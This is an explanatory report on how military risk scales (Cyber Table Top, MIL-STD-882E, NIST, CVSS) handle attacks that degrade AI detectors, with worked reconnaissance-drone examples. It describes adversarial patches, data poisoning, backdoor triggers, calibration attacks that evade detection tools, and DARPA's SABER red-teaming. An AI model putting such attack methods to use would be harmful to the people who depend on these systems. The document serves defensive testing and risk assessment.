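# Scoring the mission consequence of attacks that degrade military AI performance

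## Consequence scales in military risk assessment

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) models to find, label and locate things. A detector scans camera, radar or sonar data and marks where objects of interest seem to be. A target classifier labels a marked object, for example as a "tank" or "lorry". A navigation aid estimates a vehicle's position, for instance by matching the ground beneath an aircraft to a stored map when satellite signals fail. Most of these models were trained on large sets of examples. Their outputs are estimates, and some are wrong even when nobody interferes.

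An attack on such a model is an adversary's attempt to make its output wrong or unavailable. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes what the sensor picks up, for example by painting a pattern on a vehicle's roof, so that the model misreads it. In a data poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the model's training examples, and the resulting fault is still there when the model enters service. An adversary can also break into the computer and switch the model off.

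A crew can see when a detector has stopped working, but after evasion or poisoning the detector typically keeps running and reporting, and only its errors change. This outcome is called probabilistic degradation, a change in how often, when or how confidently an AI system is wrong while it keeps running. Binary compromise is an attack outcome treated as all or nothing, with the function or data either lost or intact.

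The offices that develop and buy weapons, known as programmes, cannot test a system against every attack. They therefore rate each attack by its likelihood and its consequence, meaning how bad the result is if the attack succeeds, and test the worst combinations first. The consequence scales come largely from accident prevention and computer security, where the typical event is a broken part or a leaked file, so an attack that changes a system's error rate has no obvious place on them.

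### Detection, false alarms and a drone

For each object in view, a detector produces a confidence score, a number (usually between 0 and 1) that estimates how likely the object is to be a target. The system reports a target if the score is at or above a decision threshold, and otherwise reports nothing.

Detection probability, which machine-learning engineers call recall, is the share of real targets that the system reports. False-alarm probability is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. If an engineer lowers the threshold for reporting a target, the system catches more real targets but also raises more false alarms, so a detection probability means little without the false-alarm probability at the same threshold.

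In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance drone passes over 1,000 objects, 20 of them targets, and alerts a human operator whenever its detector reports a target. The detection probability is 0.90 and the false-alarm probability is 0.01. On average, the detector finds 18 targets, misses 2, and raises 9.8 false alarms from the 980 non-targets. The operator receives about 28 alerts, and the detector's precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 65%.

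Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 judgements that are correct, is 98.8%. This high figure is not very informative, because a detector that never reported anything would score 98.0%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with a model that always predicts "no terrorist attack", which is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

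If an attack lowers the detection probability to 0.70 and leaves the false alarms unchanged, the drone finds 14 targets instead of 18. Missed targets triple, from 2 to 6, while accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 98.4%. An assessment team has to rate this loss as minor, partial or major, and much depends on the rating.

### The Cyber Table Top impact table

US defence policy requires a mission-based cyber risk assessment, a process that rates attacks by likelihood and by effect on a stated mission. One of the cheaper ways to carry it out is the Cyber Table Top, a wargame on paper followed by some weeks of analysis. The procedure is in the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), whose version 3.1 appeared in March 2026. (The Department of War is the US Department of Defense under its new name.)

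A control team runs the exercise. A second team plays the crews who carry out the mission, and a third, the opposing force, proposes attacks to stop them. Afterwards, a smaller group of analysts rates each attack's likelihood and impact, typically from 1 to 5. The likelihood rating combines the attack's cost to the adversary with its chance of technical success. It does not account for whether any adversary intends to try the attack. The impact rating comes from a table that the control team drafts before the exercise. A five-by-five matrix then converts the two ratings into a level of risk.

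The impact score strongly affects the risk rating. The matrix follows a table in SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which a low-impact attack stays at low risk even when its success is almost certain. A programme that scores the impact of a degrading attack at 2 has therefore largely decided to treat it as a minor concern, however easy the attack is.

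The guide's example of an impact table runs as follows.

| Impact | Mission | Data loss | System performance | Delay to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Non-mission capable | Classified | Severely impacted, or total loss of functionality | More than 2.5 hours |
| 4 | Non to partially mission capable | Controlled unclassified, or new technology | Major loss of functionality | 1 to 2.5 hours |
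| 3 | Partially mission capable | Controlled unclassified | Partial loss of functionality | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 2 | Partially to fully mission capable | Public access level | Marginally impacted | 5 to 30 minutes |
| 1 | Fully mission capable | No data compromised | Not impacted | Less than 5 minutes |

Binary compromise is clearest in the data loss column, where each item of data is either compromised or not. The five levels rank attacks by how sensitive the leaked data were. No level covers data that stay on board but become wrong, so a poisoned detector that leaks nothing scores 1.

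The delay column has real numbers in it, but they measure interruption. In the guide's running example, two surveillance drones take turns over a terrorist camp for 24 hours, looking for one man, and the opposing force wants to prevent useful video of him. An attack that grounds the drones for three hours scores 5 for delay, while one that leaves them flying for the full 24 hours with a detector that misses three targets in ten scores 1, because nothing is late. Misses cause delay only if somebody notices them and has to search the same ground again, and the example scenario assumes that the operators fully trust the system and its data links.

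The remaining column, system performance, does have middle levels. "Marginally impacted" and "partial loss of functionality" naturally describe a detector that has got worse, but the column has no rule for converting an error rate into a level. "Loss of functionality" also fits a system that has lost a feature, such as one of its two cameras, better than a system that still has every feature but makes more mistakes in all of them.

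Three analysts could agree that the drone's detection probability fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and still score the consequence differently. One could defend a 2 because the system works and still finds most targets. Another could call it a partial loss and enter a 3, and a third could enter a 4 because misses tripled. If the attack is highly likely to succeed, those scores correspond to low, moderate and high risk in the matrix.

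The Department of War presents the table as notional. Programmes may change the columns and need not fill every row, and each operational team has to work out what fully, partially and non-mission capable mean for its own system. Nothing in the guide prevents a team from writing "finds fewer than 15 of 20 targets" into row 3. Degrading attacks are also in scope. The sample objectives for the opposing force include "degrade", which means making sensors and subsystems less effective, and "deceive", which means altering data messages. The process therefore covers such attacks but leaves their scoring to judgement. The guide warns that the longer a team waits to set its criteria, the greater the risk that it inflates or deflates the scores to fit what it already believed.

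### The severity categories of MIL-STD-882E

Safety engineers use an older scale from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), which sorts accidents into four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the results listed for that category.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental impact | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
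| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | One or more lost work days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

These thresholds are much more precise than "partial loss of functionality", but they measure the severity of a mishap, which is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. A mishap either happens or does not, and its category depends on the harm it could do once it has happened. If a faulty position estimate causes a $3 million drone to fly into a hillside, the loss is critical (category 2) whether an attack switched the navigation aid off or made its large errors twice as common.

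Under this standard, an error rate affects a mishap's probability level, which engineers assign alongside its severity category. The levels run from "frequent" (likely to occur often in the life of an item) to "improbable" (generally less than one in a million), with a further level for hazards that a design change has eliminated. Good data on rates, where available, take precedence over verbal judgement. A critical mishap that moves from "remote" to "probable" goes from medium to high risk, so an attack that doubles or triples an error rate can raise the risk without changing the severity category. Whether a model's errors belong in the probability level when an adversary causes them is a separate question.

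MIL-STD-882E also covers wrong outputs, despite its reputation as a hardware standard. It defines a safety-critical function as one whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation" leads directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap, and a detector that runs but misleads is operating incorrectly. The standard is less suited to errors that cause no immediate harm. A false alarm that leads to a strike on a civilian car is a category 1 mishap. A missed missile launcher is arguably not a mishap, because the drone returns undamaged and its crew is unhurt. The launcher may kill people the next day, but that would be a deliberate enemy act. For the drone over 1,000 objects, the four categories can capture some of the 9.8 false alarms but very little of the missed targets, even though the mission is flown to find targets.

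The standard is under review. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1, which the department issued on 27 September 2023. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and a reference to requirements for limiting it, but the listed edits do not change the severity table. A year later, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A revision F would follow only if the working group recommended one and the department's standardisation council approved it. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May 2026 still cites 882E, so revision F seems not to have been issued. In the meantime, programmes may tailor the severity categories with formal approval.

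### Ratings from computer security

The two remaining scales come from information security. Both start from a definition of impact that NIST uses across its publications, which grades the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability by the harm it could do. Confidentiality is lost when secrets leak, integrity when somebody alters data improperly, and availability when people cannot reach or use a system. For each type of loss, NIST (2017) rates the impact as low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

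An analyst first establishes whether there has been a "loss" of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which is a yes-or-no judgment, and then grades the damage. A detector with a lower detection probability fits this scheme awkwardly. It is still available and has leaked nothing. After an evasion attack, even its integrity is intact in the ordinary sense, because the camera accurately recorded a painted roof and the files on board are unchanged. A strict reader could therefore conclude that no impact has occurred. It is more sensible to count a wrong output as a loss of integrity, but the analyst must then decide how much integrity a detector loses when it finds 14 targets instead of 18.

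The 2012 revision of SP 800-30 expands the three levels to five, and its descriptions fit degraded AI performance better than those of any other scale here. Very low impact means negligible effects. At low impact, the organisation can still perform its primary functions, but with noticeably reduced effectiveness. At moderate impact, effectiveness is significantly reduced. At high impact, the organisation can no longer perform one or more of its primary functions. Very high impact means several severe or catastrophic effects at once. A degraded detector reduces effectiveness, so the low and moderate levels come close to describing probabilistic degradation explicitly. The guidance does not define the boundary between "noticeably" and "significantly" reduced.

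The guide also assigns the levels numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, with 5 to 20 for low, 21 to 79 for moderate and 80 to 95 for high. These numbers only rank the levels and don't measure any quantity, so they shouldn't be used as percentages. In the drone example, detection probability fell by 22% of its original value. Although 22 is just inside the moderate range, the consequence isn't necessarily moderate, because a 22% fall in detection might ruin one mission and hardly matter to another.

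The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates flaws in software from 0 to 10. Security teams use it to decide which flaws to repair first. It has just three settings for each kind of impact: none, low and high. In version 3.1 these carry the weights 0, 0.22 and 0.56, and the analyst combines them into an impact value:

impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. When all three are rated high, the impact value is about 0.91. An attack that only makes some outputs wrong has C and A at 0. If the analyst rates integrity low, the impact value is 0.22 whether the attack spoils one output in a hundred or one in three.

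Low is a middle setting, meant for an attacker who can alter some data without controlling what follows, and for performance that drops without stopping. High covers complete loss, but an analyst may also choose it for a partial loss with a direct and serious consequence. This option keeps the scale from being strictly binary, but the analyst must then decide what counts as "serious", and that decision moves the impact value from 0.22 to 0.56 with nothing in between. Version 4.0, from 2023, keeps the three settings and rates effects on the flawed system separately from effects on other systems downstream. This helps somewhat with a drone, since most of the harm from a bad detector happens to whoever acts on its alerts.

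### What US test policy asks for

The scales have no rule for error rates, but the policy on testing AI might. The principal document is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoD Manual 5000.101, in effect since 9 December 2024. It governs operational tests, which examine whether a system does its job in realistic use, and live fire tests, which examine survivability and lethality. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers the drone's detector. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department intends to add both once their test procedures mature.

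The manual separates what tests "must" include from what they "may" include. Testers must evaluate the consequences of potential errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities once the model is part of the larger system. Live fire tests must include poisoning and evasion. The test strategy must contain metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and must describe how testers will derive further metrics to suit the mission. The sentence that comes closest to linking error rates with consequences is about mapping the model's capabilities to operational and system requirements. It appears under "may", so connecting a measured error rate to a requirement is optional. The manual provides no formula, threshold or worked case for this step or for evaluating the consequences of errors.

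The Department of Defense's February 2025 developmental test guidebook, which covers tests during design and development, is more direct. Its list of risk tasks, which follows NIST's framework for managing AI risk, includes "map model performance metrics to mission performance metrics" but gives no procedure for doing so. The chapter on classification metrics adds that after testers count true and false positives and negatives, the evaluation must relate those counts to mission effectiveness, which depends on exactly what the model got right and wrong.

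That chapter gives better guidance on what to avoid. Precision and recall both ignore correct rejections, so they can mislead where correct rejections matter to the mission. The popular F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number and treats them as equally important, which commanders rarely do. A poorly chosen metric can do more harm than having no metric. The guidebook also warns that machine-learning systems often do not degrade smoothly at the edge of a known envelope, and that testers will typically need to characterise average and worst-case performance separately. This matters for any consequence score. A detection probability of 0.90 over 1,000 objects could hide a patch of terrain, or a paint scheme, for which the probability is close to zero.

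The closest thing to a method is the advice that testers ask warfighters how important precision is relative to recall, then check that the model's training and assessment reflect the answer. For the drone, this would show whether its users mind a missed target more than a false alarm, and perhaps by how much. It would not by itself determine how many missed targets reduce a mission from fully capable to partially capable.

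## How attacks change an AI model's error rates, confidence and reliability over time

The drop in the drone's detection probability from 0.90 to 0.70 is the simplest form of probabilistic degradation, in which one error rate rises and stays higher. An attack can also distort the confidence scores without changing either error rate, or make the detector fail on a few flights while it works normally on the rest. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, groups all of these under "AI corruption". The term covers any manipulation, deliberate or accidental, that makes a system give missing, inaccurate or misleading results, or that denies or degrades its use.

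### Higher error rates

Evasion attacks change the model's input. The model has learned to associate certain visual features with high confidence, so an adversary can move an object's score across the decision threshold by adding or covering features. The detector misses a real vehicle whose score drops below the threshold and raises a false alarm when the score for empty ground rises above it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes a poster that blends into the road surface and makes a car's detector report an object that is not there. The poster worked both on a computer and in physical trials.

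Poisoning changes what the model learns. Smith, Martinez and colleagues describe two motives for it in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*. An adversary may want the model to perform worse, which raises its error rates overall, or may want to dictate the output whenever a chosen feature appears. They also point out that an intruder can do damage without altering the model, by editing a settings file that holds the decision threshold.

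Testers can track these changes with detection probability and false-alarm probability, provided they measure both at the threshold the drone will use. Overall accuracy misses most of the change when targets are rare. Published experiments often report mean average precision (mAP) instead of these two rates. mAP averages a detector's precision over the whole range of recall and then over the types of object, so a perfect detector scores 100%.

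Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used this measure on a detector that finds cars from above. They had full knowledge of the detector and designed patterns to suppress its scores, then digitally inserted the patterns into aerial images of a street. Without a pattern, mAP was 56%. A pattern on the car's roof cut it to 6%, strips around the car to 7%, and strips along two sides to 11%.

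The experiment also tested a random, unoptimised pattern as a control. On the roof, it cut mAP to 20%, a loss of 36 points compared with 50 for the optimised pattern. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised designs, but for the roof pattern most of it seems to come from covering the roof at all. This makes an attack more likely, because a random sheet takes almost no effort to design, but it hardly changes the consequence rating, since the detector performs badly with either pattern.

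Simulated bad weather, with no pattern in the image, lowered mAP from 56% to 34%. A programme that tests an attack in fog and compares the result with a clear-day baseline would therefore attribute the fog's effect to the attack. Because mAP averages over thresholds, a team also cannot calculate from a fall from 56% to 6% how many targets the drone would miss at the threshold it uses.

### Errors aimed at one target

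Even a correct detection probability is an average over targets, so it may not show which types of target the drone misses. Suppose that 5 of the drone's 20 targets are missile launchers and the other 15 are lorries. An attack that lowers detection to 0.70 for both types leaves the drone finding an average of 3.5 launchers and 10.5 lorries per sortie. Another attack might leave detection at 0.90 for lorries but lower it to 0.10 for launchers. The drone then finds an average of 13.5 lorries and, on most sorties, no launchers. In both cases it finds an average of 14 of the 20 targets, and the overall detection probability and accuracy are the same.

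Attackers can target a single type of object, at least against some sensors. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) tested detectors that recognise drones by their radio signals. The researchers broadcast a signal designed to hide one commercial model, the Mavic 2 Zoom, while three other drones flew. The detector's rate of missing the other drones rose by at most 18.3%, which the researchers count as largely preserved detection. Random radio noise had a negligible effect on detection of the Mavic, so the effect came from the signal's design rather than its power.

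Without an attack, a model makes errors on targets that are hard to see, such as small vehicles or vehicles in shadow. An adversary hides the targets it most wants to keep, so the model misses the ones the mission most needs to find. An adversary can also concentrate the misses in one place, for example by putting patterns only on the vehicles around one bridge. A scorer therefore needs error rates broken down by target type and location, and needs the overall rate only to check the arithmetic.

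### Confidence scores that no longer match the errors

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores agree with the share of its outputs that are correct. Of all the alerts that carry a score of 0.9, nine in ten should be real targets. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts outputs into groups with similar scores, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

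calibration error = sum over groups of (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average score|

For example, the drone might produce 100 alerts over several sorties with a decision threshold of 0.4. Half have a score of 0.9, and 45 of those 50 are real targets. The other half have a score of 0.4, and 20 of those 50 are real. The share correct equals the score in both groups, so the calibration error is 0. If an attack raises the score of every alert to 1.0, all 100 fall into one group, 65 of them are correct, and the calibration error rises to 0.35. The detector still reports the same objects, so its detection probability, false-alarm probability, precision and accuracy do not change.

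*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) showed that an adversary can deliberately make a model's confidence less reliable without reducing its accuracy. The attacks made small digital changes to images that shifted the model's confidence but not its label. One model tested recognised German traffic signs with 97.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.019. The most damaging attack lowered its confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones, which increased the calibration error to 0.419 while accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

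An attack that only raised confidence looked almost harmless when measured by calibration error. It pushed the traffic-sign model's average confidence score to 0.998, yet the calibration error reached only 0.029. When every score is close to 1, the calibration error is roughly the share of wrong answers, which was 2.8% for this model. On a set of everyday photographs, the attack even reduced the calibration error, from 0.035 to 0.028, because the model had been slightly underconfident beforehand. A programme that tracked only calibration error would have recorded an improvement, even though the model had become more confident in its wrong answers.

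The drone has more room for harm because about 35% of its alerts are already false. A scorer should ask for the confidence scores on correct and incorrect alerts separately, since people may act on a false alert with high confidence when they would have checked one with low confidence. Calibration measured on alerts also leaves out missed targets, because an object the detector does not report has no alert to score.

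Such attacks may be hard to catch. Obadinma and colleagues tested existing tools for spotting manipulated images. On traffic signs, one tool identified ordinary evasion attacks with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 50.5%, about chance, against overconfidence attacks made without access to the model's internals. It caught nearly all the overconfidence attacks that used the internals. All of these attacks altered digital files, so the experiments show little about how well a painted or printed pattern could control a detector's confidence outdoors.

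### Failures that come and go

A poisoned model can behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular marking on a vehicle. Engineers call this hidden response a backdoor. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model enters service with normal detection, false-alarm and calibration figures. The National Academies conclude that testing every possible trigger is intractable. They recommend monitoring the model's performance during use, and testing the monitor by planting a backdoor, triggering it and checking whether the monitor detects it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, argues more broadly that validation under normal conditions is no evidence of how a model behaves when an adversary is present.

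Overload attacks affect the computer that runs the model. A detector can process only so many images a second, and if an adversary floods the system with data, the detector falls behind, drops images or reports targets too late to be useful. The model remains as accurate as before on the images it processes, so if engineers calculate accuracy only over those images, a drone that dropped a third of its images can show no loss. Engineers should therefore record the share of images processed in time and the length of each gap in processing.

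Outdoor conditions can also affect when an attack works. A pattern that lowers a car's detection score in shade may fail when sunlight washes out its colours or when the drone approaches from another side. Neither the attacker nor the defender fully controls when this happens.

All these failures produce correlated errors, which tend to occur together, so a second look a minute later usually fails for the same reason as the first. An average error rate cannot show this, so the scorer needs to know how often the failure occurs, how long it lasts and what triggers it.

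### From printed patterns to field exercises

Woo and Lee also printed their patterns and put them on or around three cars. They collected 7,351 video frames, filming a side street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres. They measured the effect by dividing the car's average confidence score with the pattern by its average score without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

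| Location | Pattern | Conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | On the roof | Six runs in sun, shade or both, parked or moving | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street | Around the car | Two runs in sun, parked | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park | On the roof | One run in shade, parked | 0.21 |
| Car park | On the roof | Two runs in sun, parked | 0.51 and 0.75 |

The attack still worked when printed, but its effect varied much more. The abstract gives the roof pattern's range in physical tests as 0.197 to 0.343, which matches the side-street results but omits the weaker ones from the sunlit car park. Woo and Lee also stress that the best placement changed between the digital and physical tests. This is true for confidence, where the strips around the car had done best digitally. By mAP, however, the roof pattern was already slightly ahead in the digital test, so the reversal depends on the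 measure used.

A confidence ratio is not a detection probability, because detection also depends on the drone's threshold. If a car normally scores 0.90, a ratio of 0.25 lowers the score to about 0.23, and a drone with a threshold of 0.4 misses the car. A ratio of 0.75 lowers the score to about 0.68, and the drone still reports the car. An average ratio also doesn't show how the loss was spread across frames. An average of 0.5 could mean that every frame lost half its score, in which case the drone might report the car throughout, or that the car disappeared in half the frames.

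The effect of an attack depends as much on the attacker's knowledge as on the weather. *ARMOR* (2026), which deals with car detection from a fixed overhead camera, treats physical patterns as a weaker attack than traditional digital ones, partly because the adversary cannot alter the whole image. It also distinguishes an adversary who knows the model and its defences from one who designs a pattern without knowing the defences and hopes that it transfers. Woo and Lee assumed full knowledge of the model to estimate an upper bound, so an enemy without a copy of the drone's detector would probably do worse.

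Field evidence on military systems is even scarcer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, started a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) because of this gap. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model, and that the results may not carry over to real operations. SABER is to assemble a red team, a group that acts as the adversary, to attack existing autonomous vehicles and drones in realistic surroundings. The team may combine physical patterns, attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare.

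The programme measures results at the level of the whole machine. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The central quantity is

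P = N ÷ B

where B is the system's performance without the attack and N its performance with it. A vehicle that averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 15 km/h under attack has a P of 0.75.

Bastian then combines P with the time T and the cost C of producing the attack, each on a normalised scale, into a score for the red team:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

The θ terms are weights that add up to 1. The red team aims to raise R by 10%, 20% and 40% over the first experiment. P is the useful part of R for rating consequence, because a red team could also raise R by producing the same damage with fewer resources, which makes the attack more likely but no more harmful.

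The drone version of P has another problem, because Bastian lists B as the mission success rate and N as the mission failure rate. If these definitions are read literally, a stronger attack raises N, which raises P and lowers R, so the red team's score would fall as it did more damage. The formula works if B and N are both success rates. A drone that completes 80% of its missions undisturbed and 40% under attack would then have a P of 0.5.

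DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must consider effects on multiple sensors. The ground vehicle carries laser ranging as well as cameras, so a pattern that defeats the cameras may slow it only a little. Experiments on a single image detector cannot show how much the attack would slow the vehicle.

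No measured effects from SABER seem to be public yet, and its contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the ground-vehicle exercise comes after four months of planning, and the drone exercise follows. If the schedule began with these contracts, the drone exercise would fall mostly in 2027. DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown.

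### Severity levels in image benchmarks

Several image benchmarks test detectors on blurred, noisy or foggy pictures at five levels of severity. The same level can mean very different amounts of degradation in different tests, so a team without field data can't reliably match these levels to the five impact levels of the Cyber Table Top. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied 59 kinds of degradation from three families of tests to 5,000 photographs, each at five levels, and measured how far the pictures had changed. Level 3 was barely measurable in one implementation and severe in another.

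The mismatch also appears within a single benchmark. One measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the damaged picture with the original pixel by pixel, and a lower figure means more damage. At level 3, image compression scored 26.7 decibels and frost scored 9.7, which means frost's squared pixel error was roughly fifty times larger. Damage also does not always increase with the level. For a distortion that warps the picture like rubber, level 3 was milder than level 1 on all three measures used.

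Replacing the levels with a measurement helps only partly, because the measurements disagree. Measured pixel by pixel, fog at level 3 degraded the image far more than blur at level 3, but blur was worse on a learned measure meant to approximate human perception. Becker and colleagues warn that none of these figures directly measures how hard the detector's task has become. A test result of "robust up to level 3" is therefore of little use to a scorer without the detection and false-alarm probabilities at that level.

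### What the scorer should receive

A useful record gives the error rates for each type of target, how confidence scores behave on correct and false alerts, when the effect occurs and how long it lasts, and who controls the timing. Three hypothetical attacks on the reconnaissance drone show how much these entries can differ. In all three, the drone still flies over 1,000 objects, including 5 launchers and 15 lorries.

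Attack A, a general data-poisoning attack, lowers the detection probability to 0.60 and raises the false-alarm probability to 0.03. It affects launchers and lorries equally on every sortie.

Attack B leaves the alerts unchanged but gives every false alert a score of 0.9, while real targets keep their old scores. This effect is also present on every sortie.

Attack C uses a backdoor. In one of every five sorties, the attacker activates the trigger and the detector reports nothing from take-off to landing. The detector works normally in the other four.

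| Record | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 in four sorties, 0 in the fifth |
| False-alarm probability | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 in four sorties, 0 in the fifth |
| Launchers found, of 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 or 0 |
| Lorries found, of 15 | 13.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 13.5 or 0 |
| False alarms per sortie | 9.8 | 29.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 or 0 |
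| Precision | 65% | 29% | 65% | 65% when it reports |
| Alerts scored 0.9 that are correct | 90% | Not known | 56% | 90% when it reports |
| Calibration error | 0 | At least 0.11 | 0.39 | 0 when it reports |
| Duration | – | Until engineers replace the model | Until engineers replace the model | One whole sortie at a time |
| Control of timing | – | Nobody, once the model is in service | Nobody, once the model is in service | The attacker |
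| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.7% on average |

In the earlier example of 100 alerts, attack B raises the scores of 30 false alerts from 0.4 to 0.9, where they join 45 real targets and 5 false alerts. Only 45 of the 80 confident alerts are now correct. The 20 alerts left at 0.4 are all real targets, so an operator who checks the confident alerts first goes through all 35 false alerts before reaching any of these 20 targets.

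The error rates do not determine the model's confidence under Attack A, so a team would have to measure it. The error rates do set a minimum for the calibration error. Every alert scores at least 0.4, the alert threshold, but only 29% of alerts are correct, so the scores are too high by at least 0.11 on average.

Judged by accuracy, attack B looks harmless and attack C nearly so. Attack C's average detection probability is also misleading. It is 0.72, almost the same as for the drone that found 14 targets on every flight, but under attack C the drone finds either about 18 targets or none. Because the attacker controls the trigger, the blind sortie can come on the day the launchers move, whereas blind sorties caused by glare would fall on important and unimportant days alike.

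## Separating the likelihood of an attack from the probability of an error

If an attack switches off the drone's detector, the detector will certainly report no targets on that flight. The result of a degrading attack still depends on chance, even after the attack succeeds. The detector may miss the one launcher that matters, miss a few lorries that nobody was looking for, or make no extra errors. A scorer who rates likelihood and consequence separately has to decide which rating should include this chance.

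### The chain from attempt to harm

The steps from an attack to its harm form a product:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(error | success) × P(harm | error) × size of harm

P(error | success) is the probability of an error given that the attack has succeeded. In a hypothetical case, a drone is looking for a single missile launcher, and an adversary may try to poison the training data for its detector.

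| Factor | Meaning for the drone | Who can estimate it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The adversary tries to poison the data | Intelligence analysts | 0.5 |
| Success given attempt | The poisoned model enters service | Cyber attack specialists | 0.4 |
| Error given success | The detector misses the launcher because of the poisoning | Testers | 0.2 |
| Harm given error | The launcher fires before anyone else finds it | Operators, or a mission simulation | 0.5 |
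| Size of harm | Share of mission capability lost | Mission experts | 0.8 |

The product is 0.016, an average loss of 1.6% of the mission's capability.

The error probability of 0.2 covers only the misses that the attack adds. If the attack lowers the detection probability from 0.90 to 0.70, the drone misses the launcher 30% of the time, but it would have missed it 10% of the time anyway. Subtracting error rates doesn't work for an attack on confidence scores, which can lead operators to act on more errors without changing the number of errors. The safer general method is to calculate the total loss with and without the attack, then take the difference.

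*Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) recommends estimating an attack's probability of success with a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. If the attacker needs every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. In Bryant's invented drone example, an attacker has a 0.01 chance of controlling a device on the aircraft's data bus and a 0.45 chance of then sending a false navigation message, so the chance of doing both is 0.0045. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst multiplies the chances that each route fails and subtracts the result from 1.

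The individual probabilities should come from historical or design data where possible. Where there are no such data, Bryant prefers fitting a simple model to experts' survey answers over asking the experts for the probabilities directly. The surveys have to be short. One version needed 720 questions, which was impractical, and a simpler one needed 45.

Bryant leaves the probability of an attempted attack to intelligence experts and the mission impact to mission experts or simulation. Bryant defines success as creating a mission effect. For a false navigation message, that is nearly the same as getting the message through. But a poisoned detector can be in service for weeks before it misses anything important, so a team has to state whether success means getting the poisoned detector into service or causing an important miss.

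### Counting the error twice or leaving it out

Suppose the attack specialist learns that the poisoned detector misses one extra launcher in five, and so lowers the attack's probability of success from 0.4 to 0.08. The mission expert learns the same figure and cuts the expected damage to a fifth. The error probability is now counted twice, in both the likelihood and the consequence, and the expected loss comes out at 0.32% instead of 1.6%.

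The opposite mistake is to leave the probability of an error out of both scores. The specialist counts the attack as successful once the poisoned model is in service, and the mission expert scores the damage as if the detector were certain to miss the launcher. The calculated loss is then 8%, five times too high. Both mistakes get worse as errors get rarer. If the attack adds 0.01 to the probability of an error, counting that probability twice makes the result 100 times too low, and leaving it out makes the result 100 times too high.

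The Cyber Table Top lowers this risk by giving the two ratings to different people. Under the Department of War's guide, the leader of the opposing force rates likelihood, and the leader of the operational team rates the impact of a successful attack. The responses of operators and defenders can still affect both ratings. If a crew routinely checks alerts against a second sensor, the opposing-force leader may lower the likelihood rating and the operational leader may lower the impact rating for the same reason. The guide requires the opposing-force leader to record the reasoning behind each likelihood rating, so a reviewer may notice the overlap.

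A programme with intelligence support may include the probability of an attempt in the likelihood rating. The 3.2% loss in the launcher example leaves that probability out. Because including it changes the result, a team should not compare results that include it with results that don't.

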